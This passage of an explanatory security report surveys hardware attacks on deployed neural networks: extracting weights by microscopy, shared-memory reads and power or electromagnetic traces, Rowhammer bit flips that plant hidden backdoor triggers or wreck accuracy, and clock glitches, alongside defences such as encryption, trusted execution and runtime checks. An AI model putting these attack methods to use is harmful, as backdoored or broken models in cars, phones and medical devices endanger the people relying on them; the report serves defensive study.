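The Canadian startup Taalas has since built such a chip, which shows that the idea works outside simulation, at least for speed. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1, a technology demonstrator with the 8-billion-weight language model Llama 3.1 8B hardwired into it. Taalas says it generates 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports that a reviewer who tried the company's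 online demo got about 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions.

Building the weights into the hardware prevents a class of attacks on the copy that would otherwise be loaded into memory, but the inputs and activations must still be held in rewritable memory. BitROM keeps some of its temporary data in external DRAM, and Li's design leaves part of the calculation to an ordinary computer. An adversarial example that fools a network in software will also fool a hardwired network that performs the same calculation.

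### Reading the weights out

Read-only memory prevents an attacker from overwriting the model weights stored in it, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from reading them. The weights may be a trade secret, and an attacker who has them can calculate adversarial examples more easily.

Even mask ROM can be read under a microscope. IOActive removed the upper layers of a chip until the bits were visible, photographed them and recovered all 16 KB of its ROM, which exactly matched an electronic copy. The work destroyed the chip and took skill, but it needed little equipment beyond a polishing turntable and an optical microscope. A 25.6 MB network would be harder to read, because it has 1,600 times as many bits and newer chips have smaller features. Encrypting the contents would also make the job much harder, because the attacker would have to find and understand the decryption circuit among perhaps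 a hundred thousand other logic cells.

Li estimates that physically extracting hardwired weights would cost more than $50,000, compared with about $2,000 for copying a model out of software. Nobody has tested this estimate by attacking such a chip.

An attacker may not need a laboratory to read weights that a device has loaded into DRAM. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) studied chips whose main processor and neural-network accelerator share memory. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, a program with administrator rights read every byte of three networks' weights directly from that memory, without exploiting any software flaw. Storing the original model in ROM would not have prevented this, because the program read the copy in DRAM.

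Someone holding the device can also tap the wires between the processor and the DRAM, or cool the DRAM so that it keeps its contents for a while after the power goes off. Microcontrollers that read their weights from flash on the same chip and chips with built-in weights have no such wires.

### Power and electromagnetic traces

Even if all of these routes are closed, the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions may still reveal the weights. A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles, for example on how many of their binary digits are 1. The attacker runs many known inputs, records the power use or emissions each time, and checks which guess at a weight best predicts the recordings.

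Suppose a chip multiplies an unknown weight by the inputs 3 and 4. If the weight is 5, the products are 15 and 20, which contain four 1s and two 1s in binary. If the weight is 6, they are 18 and 24, which contain two 1s each. A clear difference in power between the two inputs therefore points to 5. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker has to compare many traces. To find the next weight, the attacker needs the running total so far, which depends on finding the earlier weights correctly.

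Recovering the weights from a simple processor can be quick. In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) attacked a small processor as it multiplied two lists of 16 numbers, and recovered each weight from 22 to about 1,100 electromagnetic traces. *Kraken* (2026) covers electromagnetic attacks on neural networks, both close to the chip and from further away.

Recovering a complete network is much harder. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no earlier attack that recovered every layer of a realistic trained network on an edge device. Most recovered only a few weights, or the first layer or two. To find out why, they simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to break AES, a standard encryption method. Copying a simple eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 traces,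 and the 11-layer VGG-11 took 20,000. Even 200,000 were not enough for the 21-layer ResNet-18.

One reason is rounding. In the 16-bit format the researchers used, values between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8, so two different weights give the same total and the same trace. Another reason is that a network gradually discards information about its input. The numbers in its deeper layers vary less from one input to the next, so the attacker has less to compare.

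Noise makes the attack much harder. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces, and a device that analyses 30 pictures per second would need almost four days to produce that many. Power analysis is therefore a serious threat to a few weights or a very small network, but for now a poor way to copy a large network exactly.

The attacker may not need an exact copy. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy takes far fewer traces and can still be good enough to calculate adversarial examples.

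### Why one extracted model endangers the whole fleet

A manufacturer usually puts the same network on every device of the same model. An attacker can buy one device, extract the network's weights and use them to calculate a misleading input. The manufacturer cannot notice failed attempts because they happen on the attacker's own computer. Once an input works on the extracted network, it should work on any other device with the same weights and similar processing.

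*TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to the model helps an attacker. Adversarial attacks on an image classifier succeeded 99.4% of the time when the attacker had the model and 60% when the attacker did not. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps, but enough attacks still succeed that the network itself also needs to be robust.

Extraction also weakens other defences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, note that attackers can extract the model from many phone apps with standard tools. In a preliminary test on a small network, several existing defences gave some protection when the attacker had not seen the target's model. Every defence except retraining the network with different settings failed when the attacker had captured an identical device, because the attacker could study the defence on that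 copy and design an input to get around it.

Extracting the network from a car would remove the secrecy that probably helped commercial vehicles resist published sign attacks. An attacker could then test a sticker on the extracted network before putting it on a sign.

### Encrypting the weights in memory

To counter the shared-memory attack, Naskar keeps the weights encrypted in DRAM and decrypts them only as they enter the accelerator. His design, Tessera, combines the weights with a stream of random-looking bits calculated from a secret key. Each 1 in the stream flips the corresponding bit of the weights, and applying the same stream again flips it back. A separate key, stored in one-time-programmable fuses on the chip, protects each model's key.

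The stream must differ for every memory address. If two blocks of weights used the same stream, an attacker could combine the encrypted blocks to cancel it out. Networks contain many zeros, and wherever one block is zero, the result would reveal the other block's weights.

Tessera can limit the slowdown from decryption by calculating the stream while it waits for the memory. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, calculating the bits for one 64-byte block took 16.8 nanoseconds, and fetching the block took 43.2. Naskar projects that the accelerator would keep 98.4% of its maximum memory speed. Encryption schemes that work on whole 4,096-byte pages do much worse with small pieces of a network, because fetching a 128-byte piece can mean moving 32 times as much data as necessary.

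These are projections from measurements on existing computers and a model, because nobody has yet made a chip with Tessera. Tessera also hides the weights without detecting changes to them, which Naskar calls a security-critical gap. An attacker who flips one bit of an encrypted weight flips the same bit in the decrypted weight, without needing the key. For example, flipping the leading bit of an encrypted 63 gives −65 after decryption. Naskar proposes adding a cryptographic tag to each block to detect such changes, but leaves the design and its overhead to later work. His threat model also excludes power and electromagnetic attacks on the decryption circuit.

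### Running the network in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated part of a processor and its memory that the rest of the device, including the operating system, cannot read or change. Some Windows laptops use similar isolation to protect their face-matching software. Oesch and colleagues see a TEE as most useful for making a device show that it is running approved software before it gets the model or the decryption key.

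TEEs on edge devices usually have little memory, so many designs protect only some of a network's layers and leave the others exposed. An attacker may also know more than the designers expect. Oesch and colleagues describe research in which the attacker used the public model from which the private one had been fine-tuned. Another approach sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary accelerator and verifies the results, but the weights are then readable there.

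TEE-X fits an entire image classifier into TrustZone, the TEE on many Arm processors. It replaces each large table of weights with two narrow ones whose product is nearly the same. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights requires a million multiplications per input, while two tables of 1,000 by 100 and 100 by 1,000 require 200,000 in total. TEE-X uses wider tables for layers where small changes reduce accuracy more, and it processes four numbers at a time.

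On small pictures from ten classes, inference took 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.43 seconds for the unmodified network in the TEE and 1.02 seconds on the graphics processor outside it. Accuracy fell from 97.29% to 96.48%. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 classes, it fell further, from 79.72% to 76.44%.

A second per picture may be acceptable for a diagnosis, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. The graphics processor was almost as slow in this test, so TEE-X's similar speed does not show that it is ready for driving. In the prototype, an ordinary program also loads the weights into normal memory before passing them to the TEE. A product would have to keep the weights encrypted until they were inside the TEE. The isolation does not protect against power and electromagnetic attacks, which Wilson and colleagues exclude.

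### Making the traces harder to use

Masking is the classic defence against power analysis. The chip splits each sensitive number into random parts and calculates with each part separately. For example, it might split a weight of 63 into 200 and −137, multiply both by the input and add the results. It chooses a different split the next time, so no single part has a fixed relation to the weight. The masking has to cover the whole calculation, including the activation functions, which are harder to split. Oesch and colleagues report that chip area multiplied by computing time rose 4.7 to 5.4 times in one set of masked designs.

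Changing the order of the calculations requires less additional logic than masking them. PermuteV shuffles multiplications in small blocks, starting from a random point, so that each weight is used at a different time in each run. When Narkthong and Xu attacked the protected processor with a million traces and no prior knowledge of the weights, they recovered only the first of 16 weights. The shuffling needed 4% to 6% more logic, whereas two masked designs had needed 173% and 436% more than their unmasked versions, although the designs are too different for a direct comparison. The researchers tested PermuteV on lists of up to 64 multiplications, not on a complete network.

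Owners of existing devices cannot add circuits to their chips, so Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, changed the training. They trained several interchangeable versions of a layer and ran one, chosen at random, for each inference on a Google Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator. With three versions of each of the first two layers of an image classifier, accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, but inference took 3.17 times as long (62 milliseconds, up from 19.5). The standard measure of leakage fell by 71.4% in the first layer and 48.8% in the second, so an attacker would need more traces but could still learn something.

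Oesch and colleagues discuss another way to vary the traces, by changing the weights without changing what the network computes. For example, suppose a neuron doubles its input, replaces any negative result with zero, and then multiplies by 3. Multiplying by 4 at the start and 1.5 at the end would always give the same answer. A device could choose new multipliers each time it starts. This would be impossible with weights fixed in a circuit, and it would complicate the checks on a loaded copy because the hash would keep changing. It also wouldn't protect against adversarial examples, since the network's answers stay the same.

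### Giving each device a different model

Varying the model between users limits what an attacker gains from extracting it, while the other defences try to prevent extraction. VeilNN, which Zhang and colleagues proposed for phones and similar devices, produces a different version of the network for each user. It inserts groups of extra neurons whose contributions cancel out, makes small changes to the weights, and splits, adds or merges layers. An adversarial input calculated for one version should then be less likely to work on another.

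The researchers report an average defence success of 49.19% across four types of attack, with a best result of 81.19%. This improves on identical models, but many attacks evidently still carried over. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) describes a related method, which alters the weights so that the boundaries between classes differ slightly from device to device.

Oesch and colleagues warn that models with different weights can still share weaknesses, since adversarial examples often work on networks trained separately. They expect the benefit of different weights to shrink as an attacker captures more devices, and want researchers to report results by the number captured. The manufacturer also has to produce, test and update many models instead of one. Different weights don't help if all the devices share a password or a software flaw.

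Varying the model between devices is also hard with the most permanent kinds of read-only memory, because chips made from the same masks contain the same weights. Li puts the cost of a set of masks at $2 million to $3 million, so a manufacturer could afford a few variants but not one for every car or phone. Flash memory with a start-up check can hold a different model on each device if the manufacturer signs each version.

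## Can weights be changed after they are loaded into working memory?

Weights can be changed after they are loaded if the device copies them into DRAM. The network computes with this copy, and a program on the same computer can alter the copy without writing to it or changing the stored original. Researchers have done this on desktop computers and servers. Whether an attacker could do it in a car, a phone or a medical device depends on what other software the device runs, what memory it contains and whether it checks the weights again after loading them.

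### Why the copy can change

A device must be able to write to its working memory to load a model. The operating system can then mark the loaded weights as read-only, and it normally stops programs from writing to one another's memory. The processor blocks any write instruction that breaks these rules, so an ordinary program cannot get around them. However, malware in full control of the operating system (profile A2) can switch the rules off and change the weights to any values.

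Rowhammer bypasses the rules because it uses no forbidden instruction. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4, two common generations of DRAM. The cells are arranged in rows, and reading one requires switching on a wire that runs along its whole row. The change in voltage slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their capacitors leak faster.

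If a program accesses the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in an adjacent row may lose so much charge that the memory reads the opposite bit. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back. The attacking program has only read its own data, which it is allowed to do.

In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier researchers had triggered Rowhammer bit flips from a script in a web page, over a network connection, and on phones and servers. Li and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse as manufacturers pack memory cells closer together. Rowhammer does not affect weights that stay in flash or in SRAM, which stores bits in small switching circuits instead of leaking capacitors.

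### What one flipped bit does to a number

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it is and how the device stores the number. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

v = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

For 0.75, the sign is 0, the exponent is 126 (01111110 in binary) and the fraction is 0.5, which gives 2^(−1) × 1.5. Changing a single bit gives very different results depending on which bit it is.

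| Flipped bit | Exponent afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Second fraction bit | 126 | 0.875 |
| Sign bit | 126 | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 254 | about 2.6 × 10^38 |

Most weights lie between −1 and 1. A weight of 10^38 outweighs everything else in the calculation, so the network fails on almost every input and someone notices. A weight of 1.5 is more useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because it is unusually large but does no harm in most cases.

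In an 8-bit integer, the sign bit counts as −128 and the other bits as 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping its sign bit gives 10000101, or −123. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the flip changes this weight from about 0.04 to about −0.96. No flip can push an 8-bit weight outside its normal range, so quantised networks withstand random flips much better than 32-bit ones.

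### From broken networks to hidden backdoors

The first attacks of this kind aimed to destroy a network's accuracy. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan calculated which bit flips would increase the error most and found that flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in a ResNet-18 image classifier was enough to ruin its accuracy. A year later, DeepHammer produced such flips with Rowhammer on a real computer.

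Tampering is easy to notice when it ruins a network, so researchers then looked for bit flips that create a backdoor without changing ordinary results. Two early designs, TBT and ProFlip, needed 84 and 12 flips respectively in a small network called ResNet-20.

Li and colleagues reduced the number of bit flips needed to one with their OneFlip attack. It changes a single weight in the classifier's last layer, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. That weight links one of the layer's inputs to the score of the attacker's chosen class. On an ordinary picture the input might be 0.1, so the flip raises the score by only 0.075. The attacker then calculates a trigger pattern that raises this input to 10. When a picture contains the trigger, the input adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the chosen class's score. It adds less to the other classes' scores because their weights for it are smaller.

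Li and colleagues tested this on a traffic-sign classifier, among other networks. With the bit flipped, the classifier gave the attacker's class for 99.35% of pictures that contained the trigger. The trigger alone worked on 4.57% of pictures and the flip alone on 3.27%. Accuracy on clean pictures, originally 90.85%, fell by 0.16 percentage points. Across four sets of pictures, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.06 points. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, a conference paper from the same year, presents another one-bit backdoor, SoleFlip.

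Scanning the model for backdoors before release cannot detect OneFlip, because the backdoor does not exist yet. Retraining the model makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. After five rounds of retraining, the average success rate on traffic signs fell to about 5% across all the prepared combinations of bit and trigger, but the best combination still reached 99%.

However, OneFlip works only on 32-bit weights. Li and colleagues describe quantised models, which store weights in fewer bits, as the usual choice for phones and edge devices. Many of the devices most exposed to strangers therefore do not store their weights in the format OneFlip requires.

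### Flips in the program and in the address table

Developers often compile a network into a stand-alone program that contains both the weights and the machine code for its calculations. The code is also in DRAM while the program runs, and flipping one of its bits can be worse than flipping a bit in a weight. In an example from *BITSHIELD*, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, one flip changes the byte 10001001, which begins an instruction to copy a number, into 11001001, which tells the processor to prepare to leave the current function. The next byte completes the exit, so the program skips the rest of the calculation.

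Their survey of 13 compiled networks suggests that such bits are common. On average, 2.88% of the bits in the code, when flipped individually, reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing. About 80% of these flips made the network assign most pictures to the same class. Quantisation offered little protection, since the code has to be exact whether the weights have 8 bits or 32.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, carried out the attack on DDR4 memory. They needed 1.4 bit flips on average to reduce a network to random guessing, and 71.1% of the attacks succeeded with a single flip. The attacker had to know the network's structure, which is often public, but not its weights.

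An attacker can also insert a backdoor without changing the weights or the code. The processor uses a table to find each block of a program's memory. *Deep TROJ* (2024) describes flipping bits in this table so that the network reads one block of weights in place of another.

### Flips that a real chip can produce

All these designs depend on finding a weak cell in the right place. Roy, Wang and colleagues argue in *ROBBIN* that earlier researchers took this too lightly. They cite an estimate that only 0.05% of DRAM cells are vulnerable, in positions that differ even between chips of the same type from the same manufacturer. An attack that requires 84 particular flips therefore has practically no chance on a given chip. One that requires a single flip has a better chance, but hammering usually flips other weak cells nearby too, and each stray flip can damage the network.

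Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. With the 32-bit ResNet-20, it worked well on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the module with the most, attack success fell to 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.2%. Results were worse on the larger VGG-16, with clean accuracy as low as 52.5%. Roy and colleagues hammered at an intensity suited to their own attack, so a gentler attempt might have caused fewer stray flips. Their objection still stands, because a success rate calculated for one exact flip is a poor guide to results on a chip that produces several.

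ROBBIN starts from a map of the bit flips that a particular chip reliably produces, then searches for an arrangement of the weights in memory in which all those flips together form a backdoor. On all three modules, attack success was close to 90% and clean accuracy stayed above 83%, with both 8-bit and 32-bit weights.

Three facts weaken the result on ResNet-20. The trigger alone produced the attacker's class 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights, so the flips account for only part of the success rate. The trigger was also large, covering 10 by 10 pixels of a 32 by 32 image, or almost 10%. And the network lost at least five percentage points of accuracy on images without the trigger, which a manufacturer could detect by testing the running device. On a larger network, trained to distinguish 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time and reduced accuracy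 by 3.9 points.

### Graphics processors and shared memory

Many networks run on a graphics processor (GPU). When Chen and colleagues studied compiled models, they still considered it unclear whether GPU memory was vulnerable. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar answered the question in *GPUHammer* (2025) by applying Rowhammer to a graphics card's separate memory.

In phones, car computers and cheaper PCs, the main processor and GPU often share the same DRAM, which saves the time of copying weights between separate memories. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) showed in *BridgeHammer* that a program on the main processor can flip bits in this shared memory and alter the weights the GPU uses, even if the program has no access to the GPU.

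The attack success rate averaged 88.9% over six combinations of network and number format. Clean accuracy averaged 86.3%, down from about 92% before the attack. The number of flips ranged from 70 to 1,701, far more than OneFlip's single flip, because the researchers counted every flip that the hammering caused. All three researchers also worked on ROBBIN and reused its method of building the backdoor, so BridgeHammer extends that work to a new kind of computer but does not independently confirm it.

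### An attack without knowledge of the weights

ROBBIN, BridgeHammer and OneFlip all assume that the attacker knows the weights. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. Their attack, CoarseHammer, exploits the small share of a quantised network's numbers that developers always keep in a longer format for accuracy. In an image classifier, these are mainly the biases, which are constants that each layer adds to its sums.

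Flipping one bit can change a bias stored as a 32-bit integer far more than it can change an 8-bit weight. Flipping bit k changes the bias by 2^k steps. If one step is 0.0001, flipping bit 20 shifts the bias by about 105, and the layer adds this error for every input. In a quantised ResNet-18, a single random flip among the 32-bit numbers reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points in the median case, while a random flip among the 8-bit weights typically had no effect.

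Because almost any flip in the biases will do, the attacker can also manage with much better memory. Suppose that each cell has a chance p of being weak, that the attacker can choose among n blocks of memory, and that k bits in the target block are worth flipping. The chance that at least one block has a weak cell in a useful place is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nk)

If one memory cell in 100 million is weak, an attacker who needs to flip one exact bit has a 0.26% chance of finding a weak cell at the right position in any of the 262,144 blocks of 4,096 bytes in one gibibyte. If the target block contains 64 biases of 32 bits each, and flipping any of those 2,048 bits will do, the chance rises to 99.5%. For an attack that requires 28 exact bits, Abumandour and colleagues put the chance at about 2 in 10^113.

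On a server with DDR4 memory, CoarseHammer reduced the median accuracy of each of six small image or speech networks and four language models to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. ResNet-50, for instance, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, where guessing would score 11.2%. The attack took about half a minute. It also kept working on networks whose owner continued to train them, because further training changes the weights but not which numbers have the longer format.

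CoarseHammer destroys accuracy but does not create a backdoor. A car or a medical device that suddenly gets everything wrong is dangerous, but only for a short time, because its users are likely to notice. A face authentication system whose outputs are random is more likely to lock out its owner than to admit a particular intruder. A backdoor still seems to require knowledge of the weights. Qiang Zeng, who led the OneFlip research, called this an open problem in an interview for SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*.

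### What an attacker would need in a car, phone or medical device

None of these Rowhammer tests used a car, a phone or a medical device. OneFlip, ROBBIN and BridgeHammer all used desktop PCs with Intel processors, and Wang and colleagues leave boards such as the Nvidia Jetson to future work. To repeat the attacks on one of these devices, an attacker would have to run code on the computer that runs the model, find weak cells in its memory and usually know the model.

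Running code on the right computer is the hardest condition to meet in a car. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*, researchers in Gothenburg studied 413 reported flaws in automotive software from 2022 to 2024 and found that weaknesses had shifted from the cars' own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to them. McRae (2026) reports in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that these outside services account for more than a third of the flaws, and that their share has almost tripled since the previous decade.

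Many such flaws would not help an attacker using Rowhammer. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) describes a cloud service that left the data of about 800,000 electric cars open on the internet for months. The leak exposed where people drove, but stealing data from a server does not put a program into a car. The infotainment system, which handles music, films and navigation, is a more promising way in. In 2015, security researchers entered a Jeep Cherokee through it and took control of the steering, brakes and accelerator, and the Gothenburg researchers found that similar weaknesses still occur.

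Even then, hammering the infotainment system's DRAM cannot flip bits in the driving computer if the infotainment system has its own processor and DRAM, but it might if both systems run on one chip with shared memory. Srijita Basu, one of the Gothenburg researchers, advises manufacturers to keep the systems that control the vehicle strictly separate from everything else. This would also protect against Rowhammer if the separation included memory.

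The study identifies possible entry points rather than counting attacks. In *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, Nordqvist (2026) stresses that a reported flaw does not mean anyone has hacked a car, and that the figures depend on what companies and researchers choose to disclose. About 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating.

A phone meets this condition more easily, because its owner installs apps from strangers and opens web pages that contain code. Zeng told SecurityWeek that a phone's browser can run both the attacker's code and the AI system. But phones restrict what an app can do to other programs. BridgeHammer, for instance, has to pause the victim's program at two precise moments, and an ordinary Android app cannot normally pause another app.

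An attacker has no obvious way to run code on a medical device that runs only its manufacturer's software. A hospital server that analyses scans alongside other programs is more like the computers in the experiments. Chen and colleagues describe such a service, in which users submit medical images and receive diagnoses.

The second condition, weak memory, varies widely between modules. In the three that Roy and colleagues tested, 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of memory blocks had at least one weak cell. An attacker cannot locate these cells by buying an identical phone, because its weak cells will be in different places. This limits attacks on a whole fleet, because although one extracted model works for every device, ROBBIN and BridgeHammer require a new map of the memory for each device.

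For many products, knowing the model is the easiest condition for an attacker to meet, since attackers can often extract the model from a device they have bought or find the public model the developer built on. *Deep TROJ* argues that even an attack that requires the weights is more practical than one that requires access to where the model is trained.

Li and colleagues write in their paper that the practical risk of OneFlip "remains low", since companies often keep models secret and the attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the model. Zeng later told SecurityWeek that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources, because many companies build on published models. The two judgements differ mainly because they apply to different devices. The first fits a car with a secret network and no outside software, while the second fits a shared server or a PC running a public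 model.

An attacker with full control of a device has little use for Rowhammer, because overwriting the weights or forging the result is simpler. Rowhammer matters most when the attacker can run only an ordinary program, and that program cannot otherwise change the memory that holds the network.

### Defences in the memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory. It can correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two, but three or more may go unnoticed or lead to a false correction. It should therefore undo OneFlip's single flip. However, Abumandour and colleagues cite experiments in which Rowhammer got past error-correcting memory, and Li and colleagues note that it remains uncommon in consumer computers.

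Most DDR4 modules have a defence called target row refresh, which looks for rows that a program accesses unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It has almost no downside for the user, but OneFlip, ROBBIN, BridgeHammer and CoarseHammer all overcame it. The specification for DDR5, the next generation, now provides for a counter on every row, which makes it harder for an attacker to escape notice. Owners of existing devices cannot add these counters because they are part of the memory chip.

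Software can keep programs apart in physical memory so that an attacker's rows are never next to the network's. Abumandour and colleagues report that one such system, ZebRAM, can use up to 50% of the memory, while another, Citadel, uses 7.2% on average. Both would stop CoarseHammer and any other Rowhammer attack by one program on another.

A cheaper option is to keep the weights out of weak blocks. When Roy and colleagues tried this on their second module, the attack success rate against ResNet-20 fell from 95% to 62% with 8-bit weights and from 90% to 49% with 32-bit weights. The trigger alone achieves these lower rates, so the defence removed the entire effect of the flips. Clean accuracy returned to 91%. However, the manufacturer would have to test the memory of every device, and the model could no longer use 60.9% of the memory on the worst module. Since ROBBIN exploited at most 130 blocks,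 avoiding only the weakest might be enough, but nobody has tested this against an attacker who adapts.

### Checking the weights while the device runs

A device can repeat the start-up hash check later, on the copy in DRAM. Wang and colleagues found that a SHA-256 check just before the first inference took 2.42 milliseconds for a 262 KiB network, 111 milliseconds for a 14.3 MiB network and 206 milliseconds for a 24.3 MiB network.

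A bit flip that happens after a check goes undetected until the next check. A car that analyses 30 pictures per second has 33 milliseconds for each, so it could not run a 206-millisecond check before every picture. Checking once a minute would take 0.3% of the processor's time, but at 50 km/h the car could travel more than 800 metres with altered weights. The manufacturer has to decide how long it can tolerate an error.

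The check must also cover everything that affects the result. According to Abumandour and colleagues, most defences against bit flips protect only the weights, not the biases that CoarseHammer attacks. One defence relies on the assumption that biases are too small a target for Rowhammer.

The checking program is in memory too, so a single flip can disable it. Chen and colleagues designed BitShield to prevent this in compiled networks. It calculates a checksum of the program's code and uses it as a key to unlock numbers that its test needs. If an attacker changes the code, the key is wrong and the test raises an alarm. The test also watches for unusual patterns in how the network reaches its decisions, which can reveal altered weights. BitShield stopped 97.51% of attempts, even by attackers who knew how it worked, and slowed the network by 2.47%. It does not work for networks that run in a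 general framework such as PyTorch.

Other researchers have tried to make the network itself more tolerant of flips. Storing each weight as a single bit raised the average number of flips needed to ruin a ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. Aegis adds several exits to a network and picks one at random for each input, so that damage in a late layer affects only some of the answers. An older attack needed up to 38 times as many flips against Aegis, but the median for CoarseHammer rose only from four flips to six, because the biases it damages are mostly in early layers that nearly all the exits share.

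### Reloading the model

Reloading the weights from read-only storage undoes every flip in the working-memory copy, but it does not remove the weak cells or the attacker's program. If a device reloads its model every ten minutes and an attacker needs 30 seconds to repeat the attack, the altered network could be running 95% of the time. BridgeHammer and CoarseHammer arrange the weights in memory while the victim's program is loading them, so each reload may give the attacker another chance. Reloading therefore works best against an attacker who had access only briefly, or when combined with a check that detects the flips and removes the malicious program.

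Reloading also destroys evidence. Roy and colleagues point out that an investigator who reloads the model from storage gets a clean copy and finds no backdoor in it. After a crash or a wrong diagnosis, the stored file would match the manufacturer's original. A device can preserve some evidence by recording a hash of the copy in DRAM in a protected log before every reload.

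## Can physical interference change a result without changing the stored model?

A processor calculates reliably only while its voltage, clock and electromagnetic surroundings stay within certain limits. Someone who briefly pushes it outside those limits can make it skip an instruction or misread a number, so that the network gives a wrong answer even though the stored weights are unchanged. Unlike Rowhammer, this attack requires no program on the device, but the attacker has to get equipment close to the chip or to the cable connecting it to the camera.

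### How a disturbance becomes a wrong answer

A clock signal sets the pace of a processor. At each tick, the circuits store the result of one step and begin the next, and the ticks are just far enough apart for the slowest step to finish. In a clock glitch, the attacker inserts a tick too early, so the circuits store an unfinished result. The processor may then continue with a wrong number or skip the instruction. In a voltage glitch, the attacker briefly lowers the supply voltage, which slows the circuits so that even a normal tick comes too early.

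An electromagnetic pulse works without a wire. A coil held near the chip produces a magnetic field that changes very quickly, and the change induces a voltage in the chip's own wiring:

voltage = −dΦ/dt

Here Φ is the magnetic flux through a loop of wiring and t is time. A faster-changing field induces a higher voltage, which can corrupt a signal or a stored bit. According to *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a pulse can cause faults through a chip's closed package, although opening the package makes the attack more precise.

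Researchers disagree about whether clock glitches or voltage glitches are easier to carry out. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) describes clock glitches as more predictable than voltage glitches but harder to carry out, because the attacker has to reach the clock's wiring. In *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) consider clock glitches easier, partly because a drop in voltage can stop the device completely.

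### Clock glitches in the output layer

Lee and colleagues attacked the last step of a network, which turns the scores y for the classes into probabilities. Many networks use the softmax function for this:

probability of class i = exp(yᵢ) / Σ exp(yₖ)

Suppose three classes have scores of 1, 2 and 4. Their exponentials are 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, which add up to 64.7, so the third class gets 84%. The program calculates the exponentials in a loop, one class at a time. If a glitch makes the program leave the loop after the first class, the total is 2.7 and the other classes have zeros. The first class then gets 2.7/2.7, or 100%, whatever the picture shows.

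A network that answers yes or no often uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the processor skips the instruction that reverses the sign of x, a probability of 0.88 becomes 0.12, and every answer flips.

The researchers tested both attacks on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The table gives the accuracy of four networks.

| Network | Ten classes, normal | Ten classes, attacked | Two classes, normal | Two classes, attacked |
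|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 95.88% | 16.09% | 100% | 1.20% |
| InceptionNet | 91.66% | 10.61% | 96.25% | 1.10% |
| ResNet | 88.38% | 10.92% | 91.00% | 4.40% |
| VGGNet | 93.30% | 10.00% | 90.45% | 1.75% |

With ten equally common classes, a network that always outputs the same class is right 10% of the time, so the glitch seems to have worked on almost every picture VGGNet classified.

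When there are many classes, the attacker has little control over which wrong answer the model gives. A developer who needs only the winning class can also leave out the softmax function, because it does not change which score is highest, but physical interference can still change the result. Hommes and colleagues describe an experiment by Malik and others on a chip that simply picked the highest score. A single clock glitch made the chip pass over the correct class.

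Lee and colleagues also added checks to the program, which now counts how often the loop has run, recalculates the exponentials and tests whether the probabilities add up to 1. The recalculation matters because the faulty result of 100%, 0% and 0% also adds up to 1. For the sigmoid function, the program works backwards from the result to see whether it gets the original x.

In 10,000 attacks on the simple ten-class network, the checks detected a fault 92.56% of the time. In another 7.19%, the glitch failed and the network answered correctly. The researchers attribute the remaining 0.25% to the network's ordinary errors, so the checks may have caught every successful attack. The checks detected every fault in the yes-or-no network. Each protected function took about 89% longer, but this hardly affects the total time because the functions are a tiny part of the calculation. When a check fails,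 the program stops, so an attacker can still stop the device from working.

### Damage that lasts until the model is reloaded

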